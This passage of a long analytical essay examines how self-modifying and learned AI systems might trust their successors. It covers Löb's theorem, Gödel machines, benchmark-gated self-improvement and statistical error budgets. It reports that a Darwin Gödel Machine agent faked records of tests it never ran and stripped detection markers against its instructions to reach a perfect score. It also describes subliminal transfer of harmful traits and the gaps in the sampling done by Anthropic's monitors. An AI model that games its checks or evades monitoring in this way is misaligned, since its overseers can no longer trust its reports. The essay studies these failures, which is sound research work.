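*Understanding Trust* requires the faith assumption to hold exactly. *Tiling Without Omniscience* covers the case where it holds only approximately. This manuscript has no named author or date, though it cites work from September 2025. There is no sign that anyone has reviewed it, but its first theorem is easy to check against the chain above. If the agent may undervalue its future choice by up to ε, line 4 gains "+ ε", and the later lines keep the extra term. The agent can then prefer self-modification by at most ε. For the robot that expected 9.4 instead of 10, ε is 0.6.

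An agent that undervalues itself by a fixed 0.6 still prefers to solder, so the rest of the manuscript is about making ε shrink. It considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of choice and learns from the rewards. It also allows for errors in the two steps after line 4, which add to ε in the same way. Under further conditions, the agent's preference for self-modification, averaged over all rounds so far, approaches zero. In one version, knowing the agent's choice in one situation must give no information about its choice in the other, which is a strong requirement when the same reasoning produces both.

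Another version replaces this condition with exploration. The agent commits to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, but ever more rarely. Diffractor's proof broke down when the agent explored, but here exploration reduces the average reward less and less over time. Fine-Grained Fairness lets the agent learn the value of rewiring itself without doing it, by pretending to solder, turning left the next day, and seeing what reward it gets. This requires that situations recur and that average rewards don't change.

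These later theorems are harder to check and deserve little weight until someone has checked them. Even if they are right, an average that approaches zero is a weak guarantee, because an agent that acts on a preference to modify itself even once has already changed itself. An agent could strongly prefer to modify itself on rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, which is only seven times in the first million rounds, and the average would still go to zero.

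The manuscript also assumes that the agent uses the same inductor, and so the same prices, before and after modification. It lists as an open question the case where the successor has its own inductor, as a separately built machine would. The predecessor would then have to compare two sets of prices, and the argument that its preference for modification fades would need a new proof.

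## What a trained network's trust in itself rests on

Every agent discussed so far follows a rule its designers wrote down, such as "wait for a proof" or "maximize expected utility". Nobody writes such a rule for a language model. Engineers train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. They then adjust the weights to make answers that earn high ratings more likely. If they connect the network to tools such as a web browser and run it in a loop, it becomes an agent that can write software, run experiments and give tasks to copies of itself.

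Such an agent constantly relies on reasoning it hasn't seen. It may split a job into ten parts, hand them to ten copies of itself and build on whatever they report. It may leave notes for a later session to act on. It does this without proof that the copies or the later session will reason well.

### Which premises still hold

The Löbian obstacle depends on conditions that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents meet by design. The table shows whether a language-model agent meets these conditions, both on its own and when its designers let it act only on proofs that a separate checker such as Lean accepts.

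| Premise | Language-model agent | The same agent, acting only on checked proofs |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of axioms | No. What it accepts can change with the wording of a question | Yes, the checker's |
| Closure under deduction | No. It can accept A and "if A, then B" and still deny B | Yes, for everything the checker could ever accept |
| Consistency | No. It can assert a sentence in one conversation and deny it in the next | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
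| A provability predicate that meets the derivability conditions | No. It can describe what it accepts, but may describe it wrongly | Yes |
| Action only on proof | No | Yes |
| Approval of all a successor's possible reasoning | In practice yes, but without proof | Yes, if the successor may act on its own proofs |

A network with fixed weights is a program, so PA can express "the network accepts φ when asked" as a precise statement about numbers, just as it can express □φ. But Löb's proof also needs the derivability conditions. A network may accept an implication and its premise but reject the conclusion, so distribution fails. It may also accept φ but reject the statement that it accepts φ, so necessitation fails too, which stops the proof at line 2.

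Contradictions also do less damage in a network than in T, where a single contradiction would make every statement provable, including that 3 and 5 win the register game. A network that gives two incompatible dates for a battle doesn't therefore assert that 3 × 5 = 12.

The agents in Ahrenbach's logics are closer than this to the kind of reasoner the theorem covers, because they accept every consequence of what they know. Ahrenbach offers one of these logics as a realistic model of human-like agents with imperfect information about their surroundings. But whatever such an agent knows is true, and training does not guarantee that a language model's confident answers are true.

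### Adding a proof checker

Language models already write formal proofs, including most of Duclaux and colleagues' Lean code, so an agent can use a prover as a tool. The network then corresponds to the untrusted suggester in Fallenstein and Soares's agent, and Lean's kernel to the checker.

If the agent may act without the checker's approval, the middle column of the table still describes it. When Lean verifies a proof of φ, the agent acts as though φ were true. Lean, if consistent, cannot prove that all its own theorems are true, but the network infers the truth of φ from the proof outside Lean, by habit, much as a mathematician does.

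Now suppose the designers block every change to the agent unless Lean accepts a proof that the new version is safe. If the new version will also act on its own Lean proofs, the proof has to show that whatever Lean proves safe really is safe. The Löbian obstacle then applies in full. No such proof exists, however good the network is at searching for one. The designers would have to fall back on the remedies for proof-based agents, such as a gate that no version may replace or a stock of large cardinals.

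A checker also verifies only the formal statement it receives. Someone has to define in Lean what "safe" means for a program that sends emails or controls a valve. If the network writes the definition as well as the proof, Lean may verify a claim much weaker than the designers intended.

### The argument that learned systems escape

The Löbian argument fails if its premises do, and human beings seem to show that an agent can escape it. If brains are computable, then at least one kind of computable process plans years ahead, relies on its own later judgement and teaches students who surpass it, without proving itself sound. Roger Penrose has used Gödel's theorem to argue that human thought is not computable, but few logicians accept his argument. It would work only for someone who knew which program they were, knew that every arithmetical statement the program outputs is true, and accepted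 every consequence of this, and nobody meets all these conditions.

The human example shows that a reasoner can function without proving its own soundness, but it gives less support to trusting a long line of redesigned successors. Someone who learns calculus keeps the same brain, and each generation of children has nearly the same kind of brain as its parents. People also misjudge their later selves often enough that some give a friend their car keys before they start drinking.

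Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not claim in 2013 that the difficulty would block AI, and some readers of the draft wondered what the work was for. One critic argued that its value for safety depended on whether the model was at least roughly right about the AI that people would build, and that nobody had pointed to a promising research programme that it fitted. The critic compared the work to a child psychologist writing about good parenting without having met any children. Defenders answered that an AI might make an enormous number of changes to itself, and that formal proof was the only known way for people to be confident enough in each of them. They added that many useful changes would be small, and that an agent shouldn't have to alter the mathematics it believes in every time it makes one.

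The critic's question has since become harder to answer, because the most capable systems are now learned. The defenders' point about confidence applies to any kind of system, but it shows only that we need something like proof, not that proof-based agents are a good model of what will meet that need.

### Hibbard's objection to proofs about the world

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that an agent would lose any certainty about the world by giving up proof. An agent can prove facts of pure mathematics without looking at its surroundings, but to prove that an action will achieve a goal in the world, it needs premises that come from observation. Suppose it has recorded closing a valve 500 times, and the pressure fell each time. To conclude anything about the next time, it has to assume how likely various environments were before it made any observations. Even to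 count the 500 times, it has to assume that nothing has corrupted its memory. Hibbard calls the probabilities assumed for the environments arbitrary, and concludes that proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

Hibbard is right about the premises but goes too far about the reasoning. A statistical learner with the same premises can also make mistakes in reasoning from them to its conclusion, and a checked proof rules those out. Removing that kind of error matters a good deal over a long series of self-modifications. Proofs about what a program will do, given an exact description of the machine, also don't need assumptions about the machine's surroundings. But for goals like "the valve opens only when it should", the proof-based agent relies on the assumption Hibbard identified, as every other agent does, and it would still rely on it after completely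 solving the Löbian obstacle.

Hibbard's other objection is that agents in a finite universe don't need arithmetic with infinitely many numbers. He uses an estimate that the universe can hold at most about 10 to the power of 124 bits of information over the next trillion years, so the number of possible situations is finite. In a theory about a finite collection, "for all" and "for some" are abbreviations for long lists, so a program can decide every statement. For example, an arithmetic could have only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, with counting returning to 0 after 2, so that 1 + 2 = 0. A program can find out whether any number gives 1 when added to itself by checking all three cases: 0 + 0 = 0, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 1. Such a theory is consistent and Gödel's theorems don't apply to it, so Hibbard concludes that the Löbian obstacle can be avoided.

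An agent that reasons about every possible state of the universe can't list them all, so, as Hibbard accepts, it has to look for short proofs and may not find them. He also observes that a theory with a finite domain can't have a code number for every proof an agent might carry out, since an agent can work through a proof too long to store. He counts this as a barrier to restating Gödel's theorem for finite theories, but it is equally a barrier for the parent, which needs to state that everything its successor proves is true. If the parent considers only proofs short enough to have code numbers, it still needs a short argument that covers them all. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns ordinary arithmetic and doesn't apply directly here, but it gives reason to doubt that such an argument is easy to find.

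### The argument that the difficulty is only hidden

In the last row of the table, the learned agent hands work to a successor whose reasoning it can't foresee, which the proof-based agent can't do. To let a proof-based parent do the same, a designer has to add an assumption that allows the step from □Safe(a) to Safe(a), and other people can then debate whether it is true. The learned agent makes the corresponding inference without an added assumption. Its weights contain no explicit statement that its copies are reliable, so nobody can inspect such a statement, limit its scope or remove it.

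Training explains the habit, because runs in which the agent built sensibly on earlier work earned higher ratings, and the weights changed accordingly. That training justifies the habit only to the extent that the new situation resembles it. An agent that relied on copies a thousand times during training, on tasks where mistakes were discovered within minutes, has learned little about relying on them for a month of unsupervised research.

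An agent may say that its copies are trustworthy and give reasons, but this doesn't settle whether they are, because the same network produces both its answer and the copies' work. A systematic fault in the network can affect both.

Every reasoner ends up relying on some unproved assumption about its own reliability. A person who checks their memory against a diary, for example, has to remember what the diary is. So this is no special objection to learned systems. The assumption should be judged by whether anything could show it to be wrong. Mathematicians have tested PA's soundness for a century by trying to derive a contradiction from its axioms. A network's reliability can be tested too, if the outcome doesn't depend on the network's own assessment of itself.

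In 2024, Abram Demski, the lead researcher on the trust theorems for expected-utility agents, knew of no one else still working on tiling, and he argued for taking it up again. If an AI system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its makers are in effect in a fight with it and can never safely give it that chance. Demski concluded that people should build constraints that the system would itself preserve, even if they don't plan to let it modify itself. He also saw the question of when people can trust an AI as a case of the more general question of when one mind can trust another. But he conceded that the theory was a long way from yielding practical advice that wasn't already obvious. He had also lost interest in the Löbian version, because results about probabilities and expected value looked strong enough and relied on devices that looked less suspicious.

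One reply to Demski was that a fixed top level might be enough. The designers would choose a learning rule that no version of the system may change, but put no limit on how capable the things it produces can become. The system would then never have to approve a successor to its learning rule, just as Amin's programs never have to approve a new proof kernel. It might also be easier to argue that a system with a fixed rule ends up with the properties its designers want.

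Demski answered that nobody knows which algorithm a trained network has learned, and that it might contain a part that makes its own plans, including plans about self-modification. Knowing what the learning rule converges to doesn't help much, because interesting systems never train long enough to converge. The other side replied that a good enough guarantee for the whole system would have to cover its parts too, but agreed that nobody is close to being able to give one. So a fixed rule removes one decision about successors but leaves open how the network treats its copies, its notes and the tools it builds. The rule also has to stay fixed, but companies have begun to let models design parts of the training.

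### Grades from a copy, and traits from a parent

A record of success is evidence about a reasoner only to the extent that something other than the reasoner decided what counted as success. The easiest record to get is a model's grading of its own work. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that GPT-4 and other language models could often recognize their own summaries of news articles, and that they tended to rate them above summaries by people or other models. Those models are several generations old, and newer ones may judge more fairly. But when a model grades the work of a copy of itself, a high grade may show only that the two have the same preferences.

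A successor can also inherit traits from its parent that no one approved. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists, then used them to train a copy of the original model that had not been given the instruction. After this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. The researchers called this subliminal learning and found that it could also pass on harmful tendencies. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models started from different weights.

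The proof-based parent could at least learn its successor's rule for acting by reading the successor's code. Here a parent or a person could read every line of the training data and find only numbers. Traits do carry over from one generation to the next, as the researchers on tiling wanted, but the process can pass on unwanted traits along with the ones worth keeping.

### Models that train other models

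*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a study at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which a model worked on the alignment of other models. The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattering a user's mistaken belief or revealing private information. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes using it to train a small open model on a single graphics processor, and received a score.

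The score for each behaviour came from three to five public benchmarks. The researchers measured what fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 percent on another scores 40 percent, and a method that closes none of the gap on one of them scores zero. The researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

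For all ten behaviours, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also paid 28 people experienced in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the behaviours, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider the comparison fair, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

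In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. The two are close in general capability, scoring 156 and 158 on one index. Sonnet 5 could change the model only by writing training data. It tested more than 50 sets in about 60 hours, and automated audits scored each result by putting the model through simulated situations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the model to a score of 65 percent, against 72 percent for the released version.

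The successor is stronger than the model that shapes it, which looks like the reverse of the countdown of theories, but Sonnet 5 never had to judge whether its successor was trustworthy. People decided what to measure, and the audit scores determined the winner. So the experiment supports trust in a procedure with an outside measure, for behaviours that someone already knows how to test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to work against when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that the experiment didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The gap on the capability index was also only two points, so the result is weak evidence about a successor that is far ahead.

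Only some of the safeguards depended on self-trust. The operating system kept the unseen benchmark out of the agents' reach, which works whatever the agents are like. But the program that read each method's code and decided whether it followed the rules was another instance of Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 has a mistaken idea of what counts as copying a benchmark, the reviewer is likely to share it. The same model also made the final decision on which runs to exclude for cheating. It excluded 2.4 percent of runs, and the true share of cheating could be higher.

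The main experiments are also relevant to the proposal for a fixed learning rule. The scoring was the fixed level, while the agents wrote the training programs themselves, including the objective and the data. Of their methods, 74 percent used text generated by the model being trained.

### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude carries out. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3 the AI does large chunks of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and no area had reached AL5.

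Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports, and used its own models to rate the work. It acknowledged that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model that overrates the contribution of its copies would inflate the figure. If that bias stayed constant from February to August, it would affect the trend less than the level, but the models doing the rating may have changed over that period.

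Even if accurate, the 26 percent figure would measure how much people at Anthropic rely on Claude, not how often Claude's work was right. People can hand over more work because they have checked the results and found them good, or because they no longer have time to check.

People review very few of the transcripts that Anthropic's agents produce. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people saw about 50 of these, or one in 2,000. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts in every thousand were flagged, so people saw roughly one transcript in one or two million. That may be the right use of their time if the automatic systems pick out the right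 cases. The number of blocked actions can't show whether they do, because it leaves out anything the monitor missed.

### An outside estimate

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a factor of 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's own version of a general capability index. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to AI use, but called that figure very uncertain.

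Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort. The polls and METR's estimate also measure different things. Someone who does half their work 12 times as fast, and spends the other half waiting for experiments that run no faster, gets about 1.8 times as much done. So the polls are consistent with METR's estimate, but treating them as the speedup of the whole company would have overstated it by a factor of about six.

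Outside estimates also have weaknesses. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Readers are therefore like Weaver's machine, which is told by its assistant that a proof exists but doesn't receive the proof. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team had some disagreements. It also quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

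Later that month the research institute Epoch AI tried a more direct test, giving six models real tasks from its own work and judging the results by the standard it expects of an employee. *Our latest work* reports that none of the six met that standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch's capability index. Anthropic based its own version on that index, METR's factor of 1.9 is based on it, and Chen and colleagues used it to rank Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. A high score on the index is evidence that a model can do many easily checked tasks, but Epoch's test suggests that this is not yet enough to rely on the model's work without checking it.

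## Self-improving systems that test each change instead of proving it safe

Anthropic's automated researchers kept whichever training method scored best, without having to prove that it was good. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, by contrast, may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

The machine has two parts that share computing time. A solver interacts with the outside world and earns rewards, while a searcher looks through possible proofs. The designers supply axioms that describe the computer, the machine's code, what they know about its surroundings, and the machine's utility, which is the total reward it can expect in its remaining time. The searcher looks for a proof that switching now to a particular new program has higher utility than not switching. When it finds one, the machine switches at once.

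If the machine doesn't switch, the searcher keeps running and might find an even better rewrite later. A proof therefore has to show that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concluded that any switch the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms.

This makes the proofs hard to find. Suppose 100 steps remain and the solver earns 1 point per step. A new program would earn 2 points per step but has no searcher, so switching is worth 200 points. If the old searcher would find a program that earns 4 points per step after another 20 steps, waiting is worth 20 + 320 = 340. The machine can switch only if it proves that waiting won't lead to a better result like this one. If the new program does keep a searcher, both futures contain rewrites that depend on proofs nobody has found yet. To count on those rewrites being improvements, the machine would have to infer that they are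 better from the fact that they are provably better, which Löb's theorem blocks. The machine can still approve a rewrite that speeds up the solver and leaves the searcher unchanged, because a proof can compare the two versions step by step without assuming that whatever the searcher proves is true.

The swapping rule also conflicts with the naturalistic principle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which requires the same rule for changing a mind as for any other action. The Gödel machine needs a proof before it switches programs, but its solver can act without one. In the game with two registers, the solver could enter 3 and 5 and lose $1,000 while the searcher was still looking for its first proof. The swapping rule also wouldn't stop the solver from starting a different program on a rented server.

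Ren, Schmidhuber and colleagues mention Schmidhuber's "success-story algorithm" from the 1990s, which needs no proofs and undoes changes that don't raise the program's rate of reward. From time to time, the program works out how much reward per hour it has earned since each change it still keeps. If it has earned 2 points per hour since the start, 3 since change A and 2.5 since the later change B, it undoes B and keeps A. This works only if the undoing routine stays intact and the damage is reversible. For example, if a change led the program to empty its owner's bank account, undoing the change would not bring the money back.

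### A search guided by benchmarks

Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. They dropped the requirement of proof because it is impractical for real agents, and tested each new version instead. The starting point is one coding agent, a language model with a program around it that lets it run commands and edit files. The loop changes the program but never the language model. It keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

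1. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores or few offspring are more likely to become parents, but low-scoring agents also have a chance.
2. Give a language model the records of a task the parent handled, and ask it to propose one improvement to the parent's code.
3. Let the parent make that improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. Run the copy on a small set of benchmark tasks, and on more of them, up to 200, if it does well.
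5. Add the copy to the archive if it works and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

A weak agent may stay in the archive for many rounds and then have a strong descendant. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, compared with 20 percent for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Scores improved less when the loop had no archive, or when agents could not improve the part that does the improving. Most of the changes were practical, such as viewing only part of a file, or writing several solutions and choosing among them.

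As with Anthropic's automated researchers, an outside score replaces any judgement about the successor, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. But the method then depends on the benchmark being sound. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, the checked version of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

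The researchers also found an agent gaming its measure. The language model sometimes pretended to use a tool, for example by writing a fake record of tests it had never run. In a separate experiment, they set the loop to reduce this behaviour, and marked real tool use with special text so that a scoring program could detect the fakes. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to. This stopped the program from detecting fakes but didn't fix the problem. The researchers discovered this because the archive recorded every change. A larger test would not have caught it, since the agent would have scored perfectly on the extra cases too.

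### Could careful judgement survive a billion changes?

In 2013 Yudkowsky described a more demanding aim than 80 rounds: a billion successive self-modifications with no significant independent chance of a critical failure. He was replying on LessWrong to Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in machine learning, who doubted that an AI needed to prove its changes safe or could do so. Another commenter pointed out that the chance of failure could fall with each change. If it is 1 percent for the first change and falls by a factor of ten each time, the total stays below 2 percent. The reply was that nobody had explained what would make it fall.

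Steinhardt suggested using a martingale, a random process whose expected next value always equals its present value. Fallenstein worked out what this could mean. Let X measure the quality of an AI on a scale from 0 to 1, where reaching 0 is a permanent catastrophe. Suppose that, on average, each change leaves X at least as high as it was. Since X can't exceed 1, the probability that it is still above 0 at any given later time is at least its value today. An AI that starts at 0.99 therefore has at least a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, no matter how many changes it makes. The effect of a single change can be uncertain. For example, a change might move X from 0.99 to either 1 or 0.98 with equal probability.

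Fallenstein objected that this mostly restates the problem, because it doesn't explain how to find changes that satisfy the condition. Steinhardt thought the restatement was useful. For example, an AI might take a risk only if it expected to learn enough to reduce later risks by at least as much. Yudkowsky asked where the guarantees for each step would come from. He argued that statistical testing could supply them only if the tests and the later situations were independent draws from the same distribution, since any change of context would void the guarantee.

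In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser 2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, asked Fallenstein about Steinhardt's suggestion. Fallenstein answered that a risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough for a 99 percent chance of success, since the risks of a billion rewrites would then add up to less than 1 percent. Martingales allow slightly larger risks on some steps, but most steps would still need extreme confidence. Fallenstein argued that experiments couldn't provide it, because nobody can test in advance how an early rewrite will turn out after the AI has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system. The only known method that could provide such confidence was formally verified proof.

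The argument continued in the comments on Muehlhauser's LessWrong post *the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. Steinhardt doubted that Löb's theorem matters in practice, because people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without the theorem stopping them, and engineers routinely prove facts about programs even though no method works for every program.

Fallenstein replied by asking Steinhardt to imagine a software copy of his brain that modifies itself billions of times and checks each change by careful human reasoning. Fallenstein expected the copy to end up with different values or stop working, unless it realized how much confidence each change required and quit modifying itself long before the billionth change. A convincing case that the copy could succeed would have changed Fallenstein's mind.

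Steinhardt suggested that a self-modifying AI could choose replacements that are easy to analyze, such as ones it can approximate by a machine with finitely many states. Fallenstein answered that this works for one replacement but not for a long line of them. Nobody can analyze the millionth version in detail beforehand, because it will be designed by the version before it, which may be far more intelligent than its distant ancestors. The argument that the millionth version is safe therefore has to be the general one that each version builds only safe successors because a safe predecessor built it. This sort of argument runs into the Löbian obstacle.

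Steinhardt later agreed, with some hedging, with Fallenstein's summary of his view, which was that there is probably some kind of reasoning that is closer to human thought than to formal logic, avoids Löb's theorem, and is still safe enough. Christiano thought Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of the work on probabilistic reflection, but he defended the question behind it, since nobody had a formal account of how an agent can reason that its decisions are good because its beliefs are accurate.

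A commenter in the same discussion described a robot that bakes cakes in a box with a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. If the robot may also rewrite its code, subject to the same veto, would the module ever refuse to let it replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one? A billion changes could include many like this, which ordinary program verification can handle. Fallenstein's argument is strongest for changes to the safety module itself.

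### Sharing out a fixed chance of error

A thousand rewrites with an independent 0.1 percent risk each have about a 63 percent chance of including a bad one, because the same risk recurs with every change. An error budget avoids this by fixing the total probability δ of ever accepting a bad change and giving each change a share of it. One way to do this is to allow the kth change an error probability of

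δₖ = 6δ / (π²k²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the shares add up to δ even if the changes never end. If δ is 5 percent, the first change gets about 3 percent, the second 0.76 percent, and the thousandth about 3 in 100 million. The probability that at least one of several errors happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the 5 percent limit holds whether or not the errors are independent. The risk falls with each change because the tests become stricter.

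A stricter test needs more samples, but the number grows slowly. Suppose each test task gives a score between 0 and 1, and the system knows the old version's average score. It accepts a new version whose average over n fresh tasks is at least 0.05 higher. If the new version is actually no better, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of accepting it to e^(−2n × 0.05²). Setting this equal to δₖ gives

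n = ln(1/δₖ) / 0.005.

| Change | Allowed error probability | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.030 | about 700 |
| 1,000th | 0.00000003 | about 3,460 |
| 1,000,000,000th | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | about 9,000 |

The first 1,000 changes need about 3.1 million test tasks altogether. This may take a lot of computation, but the process never has to stop, whereas a line of agents with ever weaker theories must end. If the system has to measure the old version on the same tasks, it needs about four times as many. A new version that is better by exactly 0.05 passes only about half the time, since its measured average is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it.

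The Darwin Gödel Machine used far fewer samples. With 200 tasks, a test of this kind can confirm a gain only if it is at least 9 percentage points for the first change and 17 or 18 points for the eightieth. Few of its individual changes can have produced gains that large, although its total gain of 30 points is too large to be due to chance.

The guarantee covers only the average score on tasks like those in the test. The thousandth change could raise the average by 0.06 but make the agent delete all the user's files on one task in 100,000. A test of 3,460 tasks would have only about a 3 percent chance of including even one such failure, and a single failure would barely affect the average. If each task were a rewrite, Fallenstein's figure would require failures to happen less than once in 100 billion tasks. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300 billion tasks without a failure.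 Proofs can rule out failures too rare to sample, provided that someone has described them correctly.

Yudkowsky's objection about context also applies, because a test on this year's software tasks gives no guarantee for next year's tasks or for an agent with new powers. So the budget is an answer to the argument that small risks must accumulate, but not to Fallenstein's point that the situations that matter most can't be tested beforehand.

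### Two systems that spend an error budget

The Statistical Gödel Machine, which Wu and colleagues described in 2025, uses a statistical test in place of the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. It accepts a change only if the test confirms an improvement within the error budget. The budget limits the probability that even one accepted change is bad, because the system treats accepted changes as permanent. Limiting the proportion of bad changes would be weaker, since a 5 percent limit could allow 50 bad changes among 1,000 accepted ones.

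Some of its tests use *e-values*, which work like a gambler's winnings. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets on the new version. On each task that only one version solves, the gambler's money grows by half if the new version solved it and shrinks by half if the old one did. If the new version is no better, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the probability that the $1 ever grows to $33 is at most 1 in 33, or about 3 percent. This is the first change's share of the 5 percent budget, so reaching $33, which would take nine wins in a row, is enough to accept it. The thousandth change would need about $33 million, or 43 wins in a row.

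The guarantee holds even if the bettor checks the total after every task and stops at any time. This matters for a system that constantly monitors its own results, because an ordinary test assumes a fixed number of samples, and someone who keeps checking until the result looks good will eventually accept a useless change. When the new version is exactly as good as the old one, the bettor's money, which tracks the evidence, is a martingale. Steinhardt proposed the same tool in 2013 to track danger.

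The Statistical Gödel Machine also saves its budget for promising changes. It screens proposals with little computation and uses a share of the budget only when a proposal goes on to a full confirmation test. If 50 of 1,000 proposals get that far, the last is the fiftieth test rather than the thousandth, and under the schedule above it would need about 2,260 tasks instead of 3,460. In experiments with image recognition, the system confirmed a real gain on one dataset and rejected an apparent gain on another. Wu and colleagues also tried it on reinforcement learning and optimization problems. The system filters changes but does not produce better ones, and the gate that filters them stays fixed.

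A group at JPMorgan Chase built on this gate in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026). Their system, SEA, keeps the language model frozen. It can change the program around the model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, and it can also change a small component that steers the model by choosing among a set of instructions. Each change must pass a gate, which records a certificate and counts it against a fixed error budget.

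A gate can only select among things the frozen model already does, so it can't help with a task the model fails every time. The developers therefore added ways to produce more variety and better feedback, such as trying several solutions and searching in small steps. The model also writes its own tests from the bug report, and the system uses a test only if the unrepaired code fails it. The system uses the benchmark's hidden tests only for the final measurement, so the agent can't tune its work to them. But if the model misunderstands the bug report, its tests and its repair may share the mistake.

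The developers tried SEA with four language models on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The choice of model mattered most. For two strong models, they compared SEA with a control version in which the added mechanisms did nothing. SEA solved 28 tasks instead of 24 with one model, and 34 instead of 29 with the other. These gains of 8 and 10 percentage points are too small to confirm with a Hoeffding test on 52 tasks, which requires a gain of at least 17 points even when it uses the whole 5 percent error budget. The developers ran each configuration once and leave measuring the variation between runs to future work.

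The theorems behind most such certificates assume that the data, the evaluator and the set of possible programs don't depend on the learner, but an agent that changes itself affects all three. SEA's developers note that when a theorem's conditions fail, it remains true but no longer certifies anything. Learning may still settle down, since Juan Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that repeated retraining converges if each change to the model shifts the data by a small enough amount and the quantity being minimized is well behaved. By the developers' account, whether the other guarantees hold in a loop like SEA's is an open conjecture.

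### Changes that pass the test but damage learning

A change can improve an agent's performance now but make it worse at learning later. In 2025, Charles Wang, Keir Dorchen and Peter Jin studied this conflict in agents that can modify any part of themselves, including their learning algorithm and the range of models they can learn.

In learning theory, the *capacity* of a set of models is a measure of how flexible the set is. A learner with limited capacity that does well on enough examples will probably do well on new ones. A learner with unlimited capacity could just store the examples. A table of 1,000 emails with their correct labels sorts those emails perfectly but doesn't help with the next one. An agent that values its current score has a reason to expand the table whenever it makes a mistake.

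Wang, Dorchen and Jin proved that a self-modifying agent retains learning guarantees that hold for any data source if and only if a single limit applies to the capacity of every model it can reach. Without such a limit, sensible-looking changes can make a learnable task unlearnable. The researchers proposed that the agent accept a change only if it improves the score on separate validation data by a sufficient margin and keeps capacity below a limit that depends on the amount of data. In their numerical experiments, agents that applied both conditions kept their ability to learn, while agents that followed utility alone lost it.

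The result concerns guarantees that hold for every possible source of data. Large neural networks have enough capacity to memorize random labels, yet they often do well on new examples from real data. So an agent that exceeds the limit may keep learning successfully, but without this kind of guarantee.

### What each system takes on trust

Every system that improves itself needs a way to tell better from worse. Ren and colleagues recall that Schmidhuber criticized EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, on this point. Much of its success depended on its user, who looked through the results and removed unproductive rules.

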